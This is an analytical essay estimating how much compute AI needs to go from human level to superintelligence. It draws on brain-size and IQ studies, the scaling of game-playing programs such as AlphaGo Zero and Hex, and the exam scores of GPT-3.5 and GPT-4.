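The best-known objection to the chimpanzee comparison comes from a 2018 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Richard Ngo later named it the *Changing selection pressures argument*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano as arguing that evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, and that these skills are largely independent of what a chimpanzee has to do to survive and reproduce. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better engineers, but there was little selection pressure for them. On this argument, the easy gains came quickly once selection began to favour such skills.

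AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they have probably already looked for simple changes that would make an AI much better at research. On this view, half an OOM made a huge difference to human ancestors because it came with a backlog of easy improvements, and AI developers shouldn't expect as much from their next half OOM.

*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reply to Ngo, accepts that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved somehow. The important question is whether AI developers would overlook similar changes, and they might well do so. Deliberately looking for improvements doesn't guarantee finding the largest ones first, and a method that researchers dismissed as unpromising could turn out to be worth several orders of magnitude of effective compute.

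One can accept everything Christiano says about chimpanzees and still reply that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to a brain had enormous consequences in the world, so modest changes to a mind can sometimes do that. Davidson supports this with a thought experiment, which Scott Alexander recounts in a review on Astral Codex Ten. Suppose evolution had always been selecting animals for speed. It produced cheetahs and falcons, and then by a fluke humans, who are slow but invented cars and rockets. There would have been a huge jump in speed even though the goal never changed.

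Davidson finds this only mildly persuasive. He thinks that if a new technique could suddenly make AI progress orders of magnitude faster, the evidence would be two to three times as likely as if it couldn't. Nobody has watched evolution select for speed in this way, and even if someone had, it would be a single case. A sudden jump from a new technique also isn't quite the same as a small gap in effective compute. Alexander points out that someone could discover a better paradigm at any level of compute, including today's.

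The reply therefore gives some reason to expect thresholds in general, but no reason to expect one just above the best humans. Someone who accepts the reply could think the last big threshold was language, and that AI crossed it several years ago.

### Brains or culture

A rival explanation is that human technology comes mostly from accumulated knowledge. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that raw intelligence isn't why humans have succeeded. Marooned European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. The explorers had equally good brains but didn't know which plants were safe or how to prepare them. Some varieties of cassava, for example, cause cyanide poisoning unless the cook follows a long series of steps that no single person is likely to have worked out.

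Fossils fit this account. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull sizes that the early hominin *Australopithecus* had roughly as many neurons as a chimpanzee, that *Homo erectus* had about 62 billion, and that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion, which is within the modern range. Neanderthals never built cities, and neither did modern humans for most of the past 300,000 years, though their brains were about as large as ours. The gap between a forager and an aerospace engineer therefore doesn't come from a half-OOM difference in neurons.

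Brain size may still matter, because culture may need a large brain. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues model a feedback loop in which social learning lets useful knowledge build up over generations. Individuals who can learn and store more of it have an advantage, so evolution favours bigger brains, which allow still more knowledge to build up. If this is how it happened, brain size and culture grew together, and we can't tell from the result how much of the gain came from brain size alone.

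If culture explains most of the difference, the chimpanzee comparison is little help in estimating the gap above human level, because the gain from starting to accumulate knowledge comes only once. Language models already benefited from human culture when developers trained them on a large share of everything people have written.

### Brain volume and IQ

Comparing people with each other avoids some of these problems because they share a language and a culture. The differences in brain size are small, but researchers can still measure them.

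Scientists have been looking for a link between brain size and intelligence since the early 1800s, at first by measuring heads. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) made it possible to measure the brain volume of living people accurately, and the first MRI study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51 with IQ. A correlation of 0.51 means that people whose brains are 1 SD larger than average have IQs about 0.51 SDs above average. Later studies mostly found less. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, carried out the largest meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, and compared it with three others:

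| Meta-analysis | Independent samples | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 33 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| 2015 | 120 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 32 | 1,758 | 0.31 |
| 2022 | 194 | over 26,000 | 0.24 |

The 2017 analysis used a small part of the 2015 data and adjusted for the narrow range of ability in many samples. It concluded that the true correlation between brain volume and IQ is about 0.40 when researchers use the best intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues responded by running the analysis in many defensible ways. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the mid-0.20s. They also found signs that researchers had published strong results more readily than weak ones, and the reported correlations had shrunk over the years. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ.

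A correlation between brain size and IQ doesn't show that larger brains make people smarter, because illness, ageing or harmful mutations could shrink the brain and separately lower IQ. Pietschnig and colleagues found that the link was strongest in healthy people, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if illness were producing it. They also found that it held across age groups, so ageing can't be the main cause.

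Comparing siblings is a stricter test, because they usually share parents and a home. If wealth or upbringing explained the correlation between brain size and IQ, a person with a larger brain than their sibling would be no more likely to have a higher IQ. Herculano-Houzel cites a study from 2000 that found no significant correlation within families. More recent studies with much larger samples seem to find that brain size has a causal effect on both intelligence and how far people go in education. These studies make family background an unlikely explanation, but siblings still inherit different mutations, so the test can't fully separate the effect of a larger brain from that of a healthier one.

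### From 12% more brain to 6 SDs per OOM

In a footnote to the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt turns this correlation into an ability rate:

1. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average have about 12% more brain volume.
2. That predicts an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher.
3. Increasing volume by 12% about 20 times in a row makes a brain ten times as large, since 1.12²⁰ ≈ 10.
4. Twenty steps of 0.3 SDs add up to 6 SDs.
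5. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, AI gains 6 SDs per OOM.

As a formula, the ability rate is

*s* = *r* × ln(10) ÷ (*c* × ln(1 + *v*))

where *r* is the correlation between brain volume and IQ, *v* is the SD of brain volume as a fraction of the average, and *c* is the number of OOMs of compute that correspond to one OOM of volume. Greenblatt's main case has *r* = 0.3, *v* = 0.12 and *c* = 1.

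Greenblatt then varies *c*. If a brain ten times as large is equivalent to a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much data, *c* is 2 and the rate falls to 3 SDs per OOM.

Another possibility is that larger brains have disproportionately many synapses, the connections between neurons, because each neuron has more neurons to connect to. If the number of synapses grows with the square of volume, *c* is again 2 and the rate is 3. For growth halfway between proportional and squared, Greenblatt calculates that a 12% larger brain would have 19% more synapses and gives a rate of 5. The 5 seems to be a mistake, because it takes between 13 and 14 increases of 19% to reach a factor of ten, and at 0.3 SDs each they add up to about 4.

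The evidence on synapses is mixed. Greenblatt mentions that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron than humans in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. According to Herculano-Houzel's chapter, the few available studies suggest that the density of synapses is constant across species. If so, the total number of synapses would be proportional to brain size, and no adjustment would be necessary.

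The correlation matters as much as *c*. Greenblatt's 0.3 is higher than the 0.24 from the largest meta-analysis. The table shows the ability rate in SDs per OOM for the full range of both:

| Correlation with IQ | Compute ∝ volume | Compute ∝ volume^1.5 | Compute ∝ volume² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.24 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

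The AI Futures Project's bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is about 10 standard deviations (SDs) above the best person in a profession of 2 million. Reaching it would take 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) at Greenblatt's main estimate of 6.1 SDs per OOM, and 3.3 OOMs at 3.0 SDs per OOM. With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence, the range is 2.1 to 4.1 OOMs. The most extreme combinations of assumptions in the table give a range of 1.2 to almost 10 OOMs.

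The 12% is also uncertain. In the sample of Xiang and colleagues, the volume inside the skull averaged 1.54 litres with an SD of 0.23, or 15%. If the SD is 15%, a tenfold increase in brain size spans fewer SDs, and the main estimate falls from 6.1 to 5.0. But the sample is small, and its spread is wider than it would be for either sex alone because it combines men and women, whose average brain sizes differ.

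### Stretching the human trend

Even with perfect measurements, the calculation would depend on extending a trend far beyond the range of human brain sizes it came from. Someone 3 SDs above average in brain volume has a brain about twice as large as someone 3 SDs below, and nearly everyone falls between them. Greenblatt's calculation extends the trend to a factor of ten. Reaching ASI at 6.1 SDs per OOM would take a brain 44 times the normal size, weighing about 65 kg.

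Like tickybob's result, this one also assumes that each step *multiplies* brain size, here by 1.12. If each SD of IQ instead required the same number of additional cubic centimetres, a brain ten times the average size would be 75 SDs above average, and the IQ gain would be 22 SDs rather than 6. The largest brains in most studies are 3 SDs above average, where the two versions differ by only about 3% in volume, so the studies can't show which is correct.

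The trend could also flatten. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* quotes a researcher, Balasubramanian, who thinks diminishing returns to adding brain cells are "very likely", partly because of the energy they use. At Herculano-Houzel's figure of 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the human brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's total. A brain with ten times as many neurons would need over 5,000, more than twice what most people eat. The need for food may therefore explain why human brains didn't evolve to have more neurons, even if more neurons would have continued to make people smarter. A data centre also needs energy, but its supply isn't limited by how much food an animal can find.

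Brain volume may not be a good measure of computing power when comparing people. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying the relationship between primate species to individuals, and her preliminary data on rats showed no correlation between brain size and number of neurons. In humans, *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the number of neurons in the cortex varied by 100% or more between individuals in each of three studies, with ranges such as 10 to 25 billion. Two people with equally large brains could therefore differ considerably in hardware. If computing power depends on the number of neurons, the studies of volume measure the wrong thing, and the true number of SDs per OOM could be higher or lower.

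People with larger brains don't get extra years of childhood to train them, whereas AI developers can increase model size and data together, which works better than increasing size alone. Greenblatt considers this a reason why 6 SDs per OOM could be too low. The lower figure of 3 also has a problem, because it counts the compute for ten times as much data, which the larger brain never received. A brain ten times as large with ten times the experience would presumably gain more than 6 SDs, so the rate would be more than 3 SDs per OOM.

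But the larger brain also does ten times as much computation every second for the rest of its life, while an AI trained with ten times the compute usually takes only about three times as much to run. Some of the benefit of a larger brain may come from this extra computation rather than from better learning, so Greenblatt lowers the estimate to 4 or 5 SDs per OOM.

The units don't quite match either, because these are SDs of IQ in the general population, while the bar for ASI is in SDs of skill within a profession. If each SD of IQ brought half an SD of chemistry skill, 6 SDs of IQ per OOM would be only 3 SDs of chemistry skill per OOM, and the distance to ASI in chemistry would double. Greenblatt acknowledges mixing the two kinds of SD but doubts that it makes a large difference compared with the other errors.

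Chimpanzees provide a rough test of the whole calculation. Their brains are 0.5 to 0.57 OOMs smaller than ours, so at 6.1 SDs per OOM they should be 3 to 3.5 SDs below the average human, with an IQ of about 50. Most people with an IQ of 50 can hold a conversation. *Chimpanzee brain morphometry utilizing standardized MRI preprocessing and macroanatomical annotations* notes that chimpanzees can make tools and learn some basic elements of language, but they come nowhere near holding a conversation. The human trend therefore greatly underestimates the difference between the two species. Either a given increase in brain size raises intelligence more across species than within one, or most of the difference comes from something other than size. The second seems more likely, given how much else changed as the two species evolved.

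### How forecasters have used brain size

Davidson used the same kind of evidence in 2023 for the earlier gap, between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and human-level AI. As Alexander's review describes the reasoning, people of low intelligence can perhaps do 20% of jobs, and judging by brain size and neuron number, they differ from very intelligent people by less than 1 OOM of compute, so the gap should be very small. But AI in 2023 could already do some things that such people can't, like writing coherent essays with good spelling, so human differences may be the wrong comparison.

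In the report, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain is worth about 5 IQ points and, "extrapolating heroically", that a tenfold larger one is worth about 120, which seems enough to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, which gives a gap of 2 OOMs. If the comparison is instead with the computation a brain does while learning over a lifetime, ten times as much would be enough, giving a gap of 1 OOM.

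Davidson's estimate of 5 IQ points for a 10% larger brain is generous. With an SD of 12% in brain volume, it implies a correlation of about 0.40 between brain volume and IQ, the highest value any of the meta-analyses supports. With a correlation of 0.24, a 10% larger brain would add 3 points and a tenfold larger one about 73.

Alexander's shorter version is also ambiguous, because "the difference in brain size between smart and less smart people" can mean either the difference observed between them or the difference that would produce the whole IQ gap by itself. With a correlation of 0.3, people who are 5 SDs above average in IQ have brains only about 1.5 SDs larger than average, a difference of 0.07 OOMs. Most of their advantage comes from other causes, so producing all 5 SDs through brain size alone would take about 0.8 OOMs, over ten times as much. Using the smaller figure makes superintelligence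 look much closer than the evidence justifies, because it means assuming that the slight difference in size causes the whole IQ gap.

Davidson gave brain size limited weight. It suggested a gap of about 2 OOMs, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 5, and Davidson's overall best guess was 4. One reason for caution was that an AI with uneven abilities might automate a fifth of the economy while remaining very limited in other ways. That objection is weaker for the gap above human level, where the AI has to be good at everything.

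Greenblatt also puts fairly little weight on the brain evidence, and more on the slower gains that AI developers have seen. But the brain evidence does raise Greenblatt's estimate somewhat, and Greenblatt expects AI's returns to move closer to the brain's once AI is well beyond human ability. In that case no single rate would apply to the whole gap. If AI gained 1.2 SDs per OOM for the first 5 SDs above the best human and 4 SDs per OOM for the next 5, it would need 5.4 OOMs to reach ASI, compared with 8.3 if the rate stayed at 1.2.

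## How game-playing AI passed through human skill levels

We can roughly estimate how many OOMs of compute AI needed to cross the human range in games, because ratings measure each program's strength and we have good records of how much compute some programs used.

Most of these ratings use the Elo system, which works out players' strength from their results against each other. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

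expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives a player a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. In chess, a beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional about 2200. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014.

### Decades for games, three years for pictures

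AI Impacts collected the dates behind Grace's objection that AI often takes decades to cross the human range. The games include chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), the real-time strategy video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020), and limit hold'em, a form of poker (*AI Performance on Human Tasks*). For a contrast outside games, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test of sorting pictures into categories.

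| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 800 Elo (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | 49 |
| Go | Better than beginners (by 1987) | Better than the top player (2017) | over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | Level with the champion (1994) | about 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | about 21 |
| Limit hold'em | Better than average (1997) | Unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
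| ImageNet | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 |

Some of these endpoints are uncertain. The 1957 chess rating comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find his source. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which would shorten the chess crossing to 40 years, but winning one match didn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that on ordinary home computers, the best program was rated 1631 in 1984 and programs had passed the human champions by 2005, so the climb from slightly above average to superhuman took only 21 years.

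The draughts program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after they drew six games. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have ranked about 13th, so AI may not have passed the best human players in 2018.

The ImageNet crossing was much faster, at three years, but it covered a narrower range of skill. The lower end is 81%, the median score of five AI Impacts staff and friends, who had five guesses per picture. The upper end is 94.9%, the score of a single researcher who practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody labels pictures competitively, so the crossing may be closer to going from novice to keen hobbyist in chess than from novice to world champion.

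### Why calendar time misleads

Years are a poor measure of distance because developers added computing power at very different rates. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year between 1957 and 2019, or 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The computing power of Go programs has doubled every year since 1990, or 0.3 OOMs a year. Both rates are far below today's ordinary pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, though that figure includes software improvements.

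The pace also varied within a single game. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, a predecessor of Deep Blue could examine 50,000 positions per second in 1985, and Deep Blue could examine 200 million in 1997. That is growth of 0.3 OOMs a year, twice the long-run average for chess.

Go shows how much the pace of progress depends on effort. AI Impacts reports that Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Then DeepMind started working on Go. Its first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in October 2015, was rated 3,144. By January 2017, a later version rated 4,858 was beating top professionals online, 60 games to 0. The rating had risen by about 1,700 points in 15 months. That gain would have taken about 20 years at 84 points a year, the average rate that Thompson and colleagues found for Go programs.

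### Chess in orders of magnitude

If computing power grew by 38% a year throughout the 49 years that chess programs took to pass through human skill levels, hardware contributed about 7 orders of magnitude. Chess software also improved over that period, so the increase in *effective* compute was larger. Estimating how much larger requires knowing how much hardware alone improves play.

The historical record can't settle how much of chess programs' improvement came from hardware and how much from software. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power went along with 242 more Elo points, and that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the programs' strength. They attribute the other 12% to everything else, such as better algorithms. But programs with faster hardware usually also had newer software, so a line fitted through the record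 counts the gains from both as gains from hardware.

Running one program at different speeds is a cleaner test. *Measuring hardware overhang* slowed down Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Its rating fell from about 3400 at 100,000 million instructions per second to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million. A home computer from 1994 could run at that speed, three years before Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at that level. The rating fell 550 points over 3.2 OOMs, or about 170 per OOM, compared with the 200 that Deep Blue's designers had assumed.

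At 200 points per OOM, 7 OOMs of hardware account for 1,400 of the 2,100 points between the 1957 program and Rybka. Software must account for the other 700, which is equivalent to another 3.5 OOMs, so the whole gain took about 10.5 OOMs of effective compute.

Hardware may have helped more in the early years. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) describes matches from the 1970s between versions of the chess machine Belle. Between 1400 and 2000 Elo, looking one move further ahead added about 200 points and took about six times the speed, which is roughly 260 points per OOM. The gains shrank above 2000. Using 260 points per OOM up to 2000 Elo and 200 above it reduces the total to about 9 OOMs. At today's ordinary pace, 9 to 10.5 OOMs would take eight or nine years rather than 49.

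More recently, software has probably contributed more than hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one, so eight years of software progress were worth 1.5 OOMs. Over the same years, a good home processor became eight times as fast, a gain of 0.9 OOMs. The post attributes 30% to 50% of the progress to computing power. It gets this range by dividing the 189 rating points added by the faster processor by the difference between the versions, which is 379 or 631 points depending on the rating list. This seems too high, because the 379 points separate the two versions on the same hardware. The total progress was therefore 379 + 189 = 568 points, and hardware supplied a third of it.

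These tests may still give software too much credit. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that people used large computers to produce some of the knowledge that chess programs rely on, such as opening moves and tables of solved endgames. Such a program therefore still benefits from later hardware when it runs on a 1994 machine.

We can also use this result to estimate roughly how much ability AI gained per OOM. Carlsen's peak is about 680 points above the professional level of 2200, or 3.4 OOMs at 200 points per OOM. If 2200 is the median professional and the best player is 3 to 5 SDs above it (the figures used earlier for an AI company and a whole profession), AI gained 0.9 to 1.5 SDs per OOM, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. If the median professional is stronger than 2200, the rate is higher.

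All these figures count the computing power a program uses while playing, whereas the gap to superintelligence is measured in training compute. Programs that learn to play by themselves provide evidence about training.

### AlphaGo Zero's fast climb

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from random moves and learned Go only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the training works:

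1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates the chance of winning and which moves are promising.
2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games, so the next search starts from a better network.

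The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reads the published learning curve as showing a rise from about 2400 Elo at hour 15, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, to 4000 at hour 40, slightly above the best human. If there are 100,000 serious Go players, the 1,000th-best is 2.3 standard deviations (SDs) above the median and the best is 4.3, so the program gained about 1.9 SDs. If there are a million, it gained 1.7. Going from 15 hours to 40 is a 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 0.43 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so the program gained 4 to 4.5 SDs per OOM.

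The upper end of this reading fits other results in the paper. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had a rating of 3,739 and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Greenblatt doesn't take the 4 at face value, and estimates a range of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM from AlphaGo Zero. One reason for caution is learning-rate decay. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a network towards the end of training, which produces a late burst of improvement that a shorter run could have had too. This probably matters little here, because DeepMind first cut the learning rate after 400,000 of the 700,000 training steps. If the steps were evenly spaced over 72 hours, that was around hour 41, just after the climb Greenblatt measured.

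Model size is a more serious problem. A network that is the right size for three days of training is too large for 15 hours, and a smaller one could have played better at that point with the same compute. This makes the program's later improvement look too steep. Greenblatt notes that DeepMind's second run, which used a larger network, seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings.

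That second run also lets us compare two finished programs. It lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, so self-play took about 12 times as much computation as in the first run, or 1.1 OOMs more. The smaller program had beaten AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, so it was very likely at least 600 points stronger, with a rating of 4,340 or more. The larger program reached 5,185, a gain of at most about 850 points, or 1 SD if an SD is worth as many points as it was in the human range. That is no more than about 1 SD per OOM, a quarter of what AlphaGo Zero's learning curve suggests. The estimate is crude, because the time limits differed and both programs were already better than any human, and gains may be harder to make at that level.

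AlphaGo Zero also depended heavily on search during play. Without search, the final network simply played the move it ranked highest and had a rating of 3,055, lower than the first AlphaGo's. Greenblatt suspects that the rate of improvement without search would be nearer 1 SD per OOM, and isn't sure which case is the better analogy for general AI. Historically, progress through the human range in Go was also slower than 4 SDs per OOM would predict.

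### Scaling laws for Hex

A better experiment would train many programs of different sizes and compare the best one at each level of compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and played about 700 million games between them.

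Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve during training. The best results at each level of compute formed a smoother line, which rose by about 500 Elo per OOM until it reached perfect play. The slope was the same for every board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

A slope of 500 means that a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70% of games. Jones compares this to a toy game in which each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to their compute, and the highest number wins. The odds of winning the toy game equal the ratio of compute, so a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time, and a tenfold advantage gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo. Hex's slope is close to this, as if training gave each program a stock of strategies proportional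 to its compute. Jones considers the match a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

The available estimates differ enormously:

| Evidence | What changed | Elo per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | Hardware and software together | 242 |
| Go programs since 1990 | Hardware and software together | 246 |
| Stockfish 8 | Speed during play | about 170 |
| Hex | Training compute, best network at each level | 500 |
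| AlphaGo Zero, two finished runs | Training compute | at most about 800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, hours 15 to 40 | Training compute within one run | about 3,800 |

The last row is the outlier, and the figure of 4 SDs per OOM comes from it. If Go scaled like Hex, the same 1,600 points would take 3.2 OOMs rather than 0.43, and the ability rate would be 0.6 SDs per OOM. The AI Futures Project's threshold for ASI, 10 SDs above the best person in a large profession, would be 17 OOMs away at that rate and 2.5 OOMs away at 4 SDs per OOM. Go and Hex are different games, so their slopes needn't match, but a sevenfold difference suggests that estimates from a single learning curve are unreliable.

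In Hex, Jones found that a program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during play. If chess is similar, the chess figures, which count OOMs of playing compute, are roughly right for training compute too.

### Far beyond the champion, with holes

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. Their ratings rose about 43 points a year from 800 to 2902, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program reached 3558. In Go, the final AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,400 points above the best human, Shin Jinseo, whose rating Thompson and colleagues give as 3800. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win one game in about 3,000.

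However, even Stockfish isn't superintelligent at chess by the rule of twice the gap. The median professional is rated 2200, which puts the threshold at roughly 4250, about 1,360 points above Carlsen. Stockfish was rated 3547 in 2021, 665 points above Carlsen. Carlsen could expect to score just 2% against it, but its lead over him was only about half of what the rule requires.

Ratings this high are less reliable than human ones. Strong programs rarely play people, so their ratings depend on a chain of games between programs, and games between closely related programs exaggerate the differences. The Stockfish team's tests found a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13, while a rating list that includes many other programs shows a gap of 379. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been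 unrealistically high.

Draws cause the opposite problem, because when two programs almost never lose to each other, their ratings hardly move even if one improves. *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling*, a discussion among chess programmers, puts the gain from doubling the processor cores at 3 to 5 Elo points, or 10 to 17 per OOM. Stockfish 8 gained about 170 per OOM at lower levels. Draughts reached its limit in 2007, when researchers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, though a program could still get better at beating weaker players.

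A high rating also doesn't mean that a program beats everyone. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones points out that this fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. It can fail in Go too. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into blunders that a decent human player would avoid, rather than by playing Go well. Human experts then learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

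KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play normally, but people who have studied its faults can beat it. Neither its rating nor its position in standard deviations shows this, because both measure average performance. Earlier programs also showed uneven skill. AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training to read "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once. In poker, a professional beat the program PsOpti by exploiting its inability to adapt to an opponent's style.

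Whether an AI counts as ASI depends partly on whether the comparison allows people to look for its weaknesses. An AI could be 15 SDs above the median lawyer on ordinary cases and still lose to a lawyer who had found a weakness like KataGo's. If ASI has to withstand that kind of opponent, the gap in effective compute is larger than average performance suggests, and nobody knows by how much. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo remained vulnerable even after training specifically against their attack.

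### From games to general ability

Games offer unusually good conditions for learning. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate the result of any sequence of moves exactly, and every game ended with a clear winner. It could also generate as many games as its hardware allowed. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version with the same advantages, reached superhuman strength within 24 hours in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

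AI research has few of these advantages. An experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result, and an AI has no exact rules from which to simulate the outcome. Mathematics with a proof checker and programming with good automatic tests are closer to Go. The ability rate could therefore be high in those fields and much lower in fields where feedback is slow or depends on human judgement.

Learning without human examples may also have helped AlphaGo Zero pass the human level smoothly. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate strong human players. This network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Imitation speeds up early learning but does little to improve a program beyond the level of the people it copies. Language models begin by imitating human writing, so their progress could slow near the human level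 unless further improvement comes from other kinds of training.

Some practical fields do show constant gains per OOM. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. But that rate can't continue indefinitely. The average error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so nine more OOMs would reduce it to zero, and the atmosphere is too chaotic for perfect forecasts.

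General ability could improve more slowly per OOM than Go did and still improve faster per year than chess did. Chess took 49 years partly because its hardware grew by only 0.14 OOMs a year, and for decades most Go programmers had tiny budgets compared with DeepMind's. If AI gains only 0.6 SDs per OOM, the rate that Hex suggests, it would need about 8 OOMs to cover the 5 SDs between the median member of a large profession and the best. At the ordinary pace, today's developers would add that much in seven years.

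## How much ability language models gain per tenfold increase in compute

Developers test language models on exams that people also take, so we can estimate the ability rate of general-purpose AI without an analogy to brains or board games. The calculation compares two models on one test:

*s* = [Φ⁻¹(*p*_new) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_old)] ÷ OOMs of effective compute between the models

Here *p*_old and *p*_new are the shares of human test-takers whom the older and newer models outscore, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into SDs above the human median.

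### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and the text-only version of GPT-4 at about the 83rd, according to OpenAI's 2023 figures. On a bell curve, those scores are 0.25 SDs below the median and 0.95 SDs above it, a gain of 1.2 SDs. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs, so the gain on the LSAT was 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

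Greenblatt applied the method to several exams, using text-only GPT-4 throughout because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images:

| Exam | Gain in SDs | SDs per OOM, if 1.5 OOMs apart | SDs per OOM, if 1 OOM apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| SAT, reading and maths | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

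(The SAT and the GRE are admission tests for American universities and graduate schools, and AP Calculus is an advanced high-school exam.)

The average gain is 1.2 SDs, and Greenblatt summarizes the evidence as around 1 SD per OOM "with big error bars". However, the gain varies a lot between exams. ASI, at 10 SDs above the best human, would be 30 OOMs away at the lowest rate in the table and about 5 at the highest.

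Some of the disagreement comes from how exam results are reported. AP Calculus has only five grades, so each covers a range of percentiles. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade, which put it in the bottom 7%, and that GPT-4's grade put it between the 43rd and 59th percentiles. The gain could be as small as 1.3 SDs and has no upper limit, because the lowest grade extends to the 0th percentile, which is infinitely many SDs below the median.

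The compute gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is also a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. Greenblatt relies on outside estimates that GPT-3.5 used about a tenth as much, and on its launch price, which was about a twentieth of GPT-4's per token. Together, these suggest that GPT-3.5 was a tenth the size and trained on a similar amount of data. Training a small model on that much data makes it cheaper to run but wastes some of the training compute, so the gap in *effective* compute was probably more than tenfold. If it was a hundredfold, the average rate falls to 0.6 SDs per OOM.

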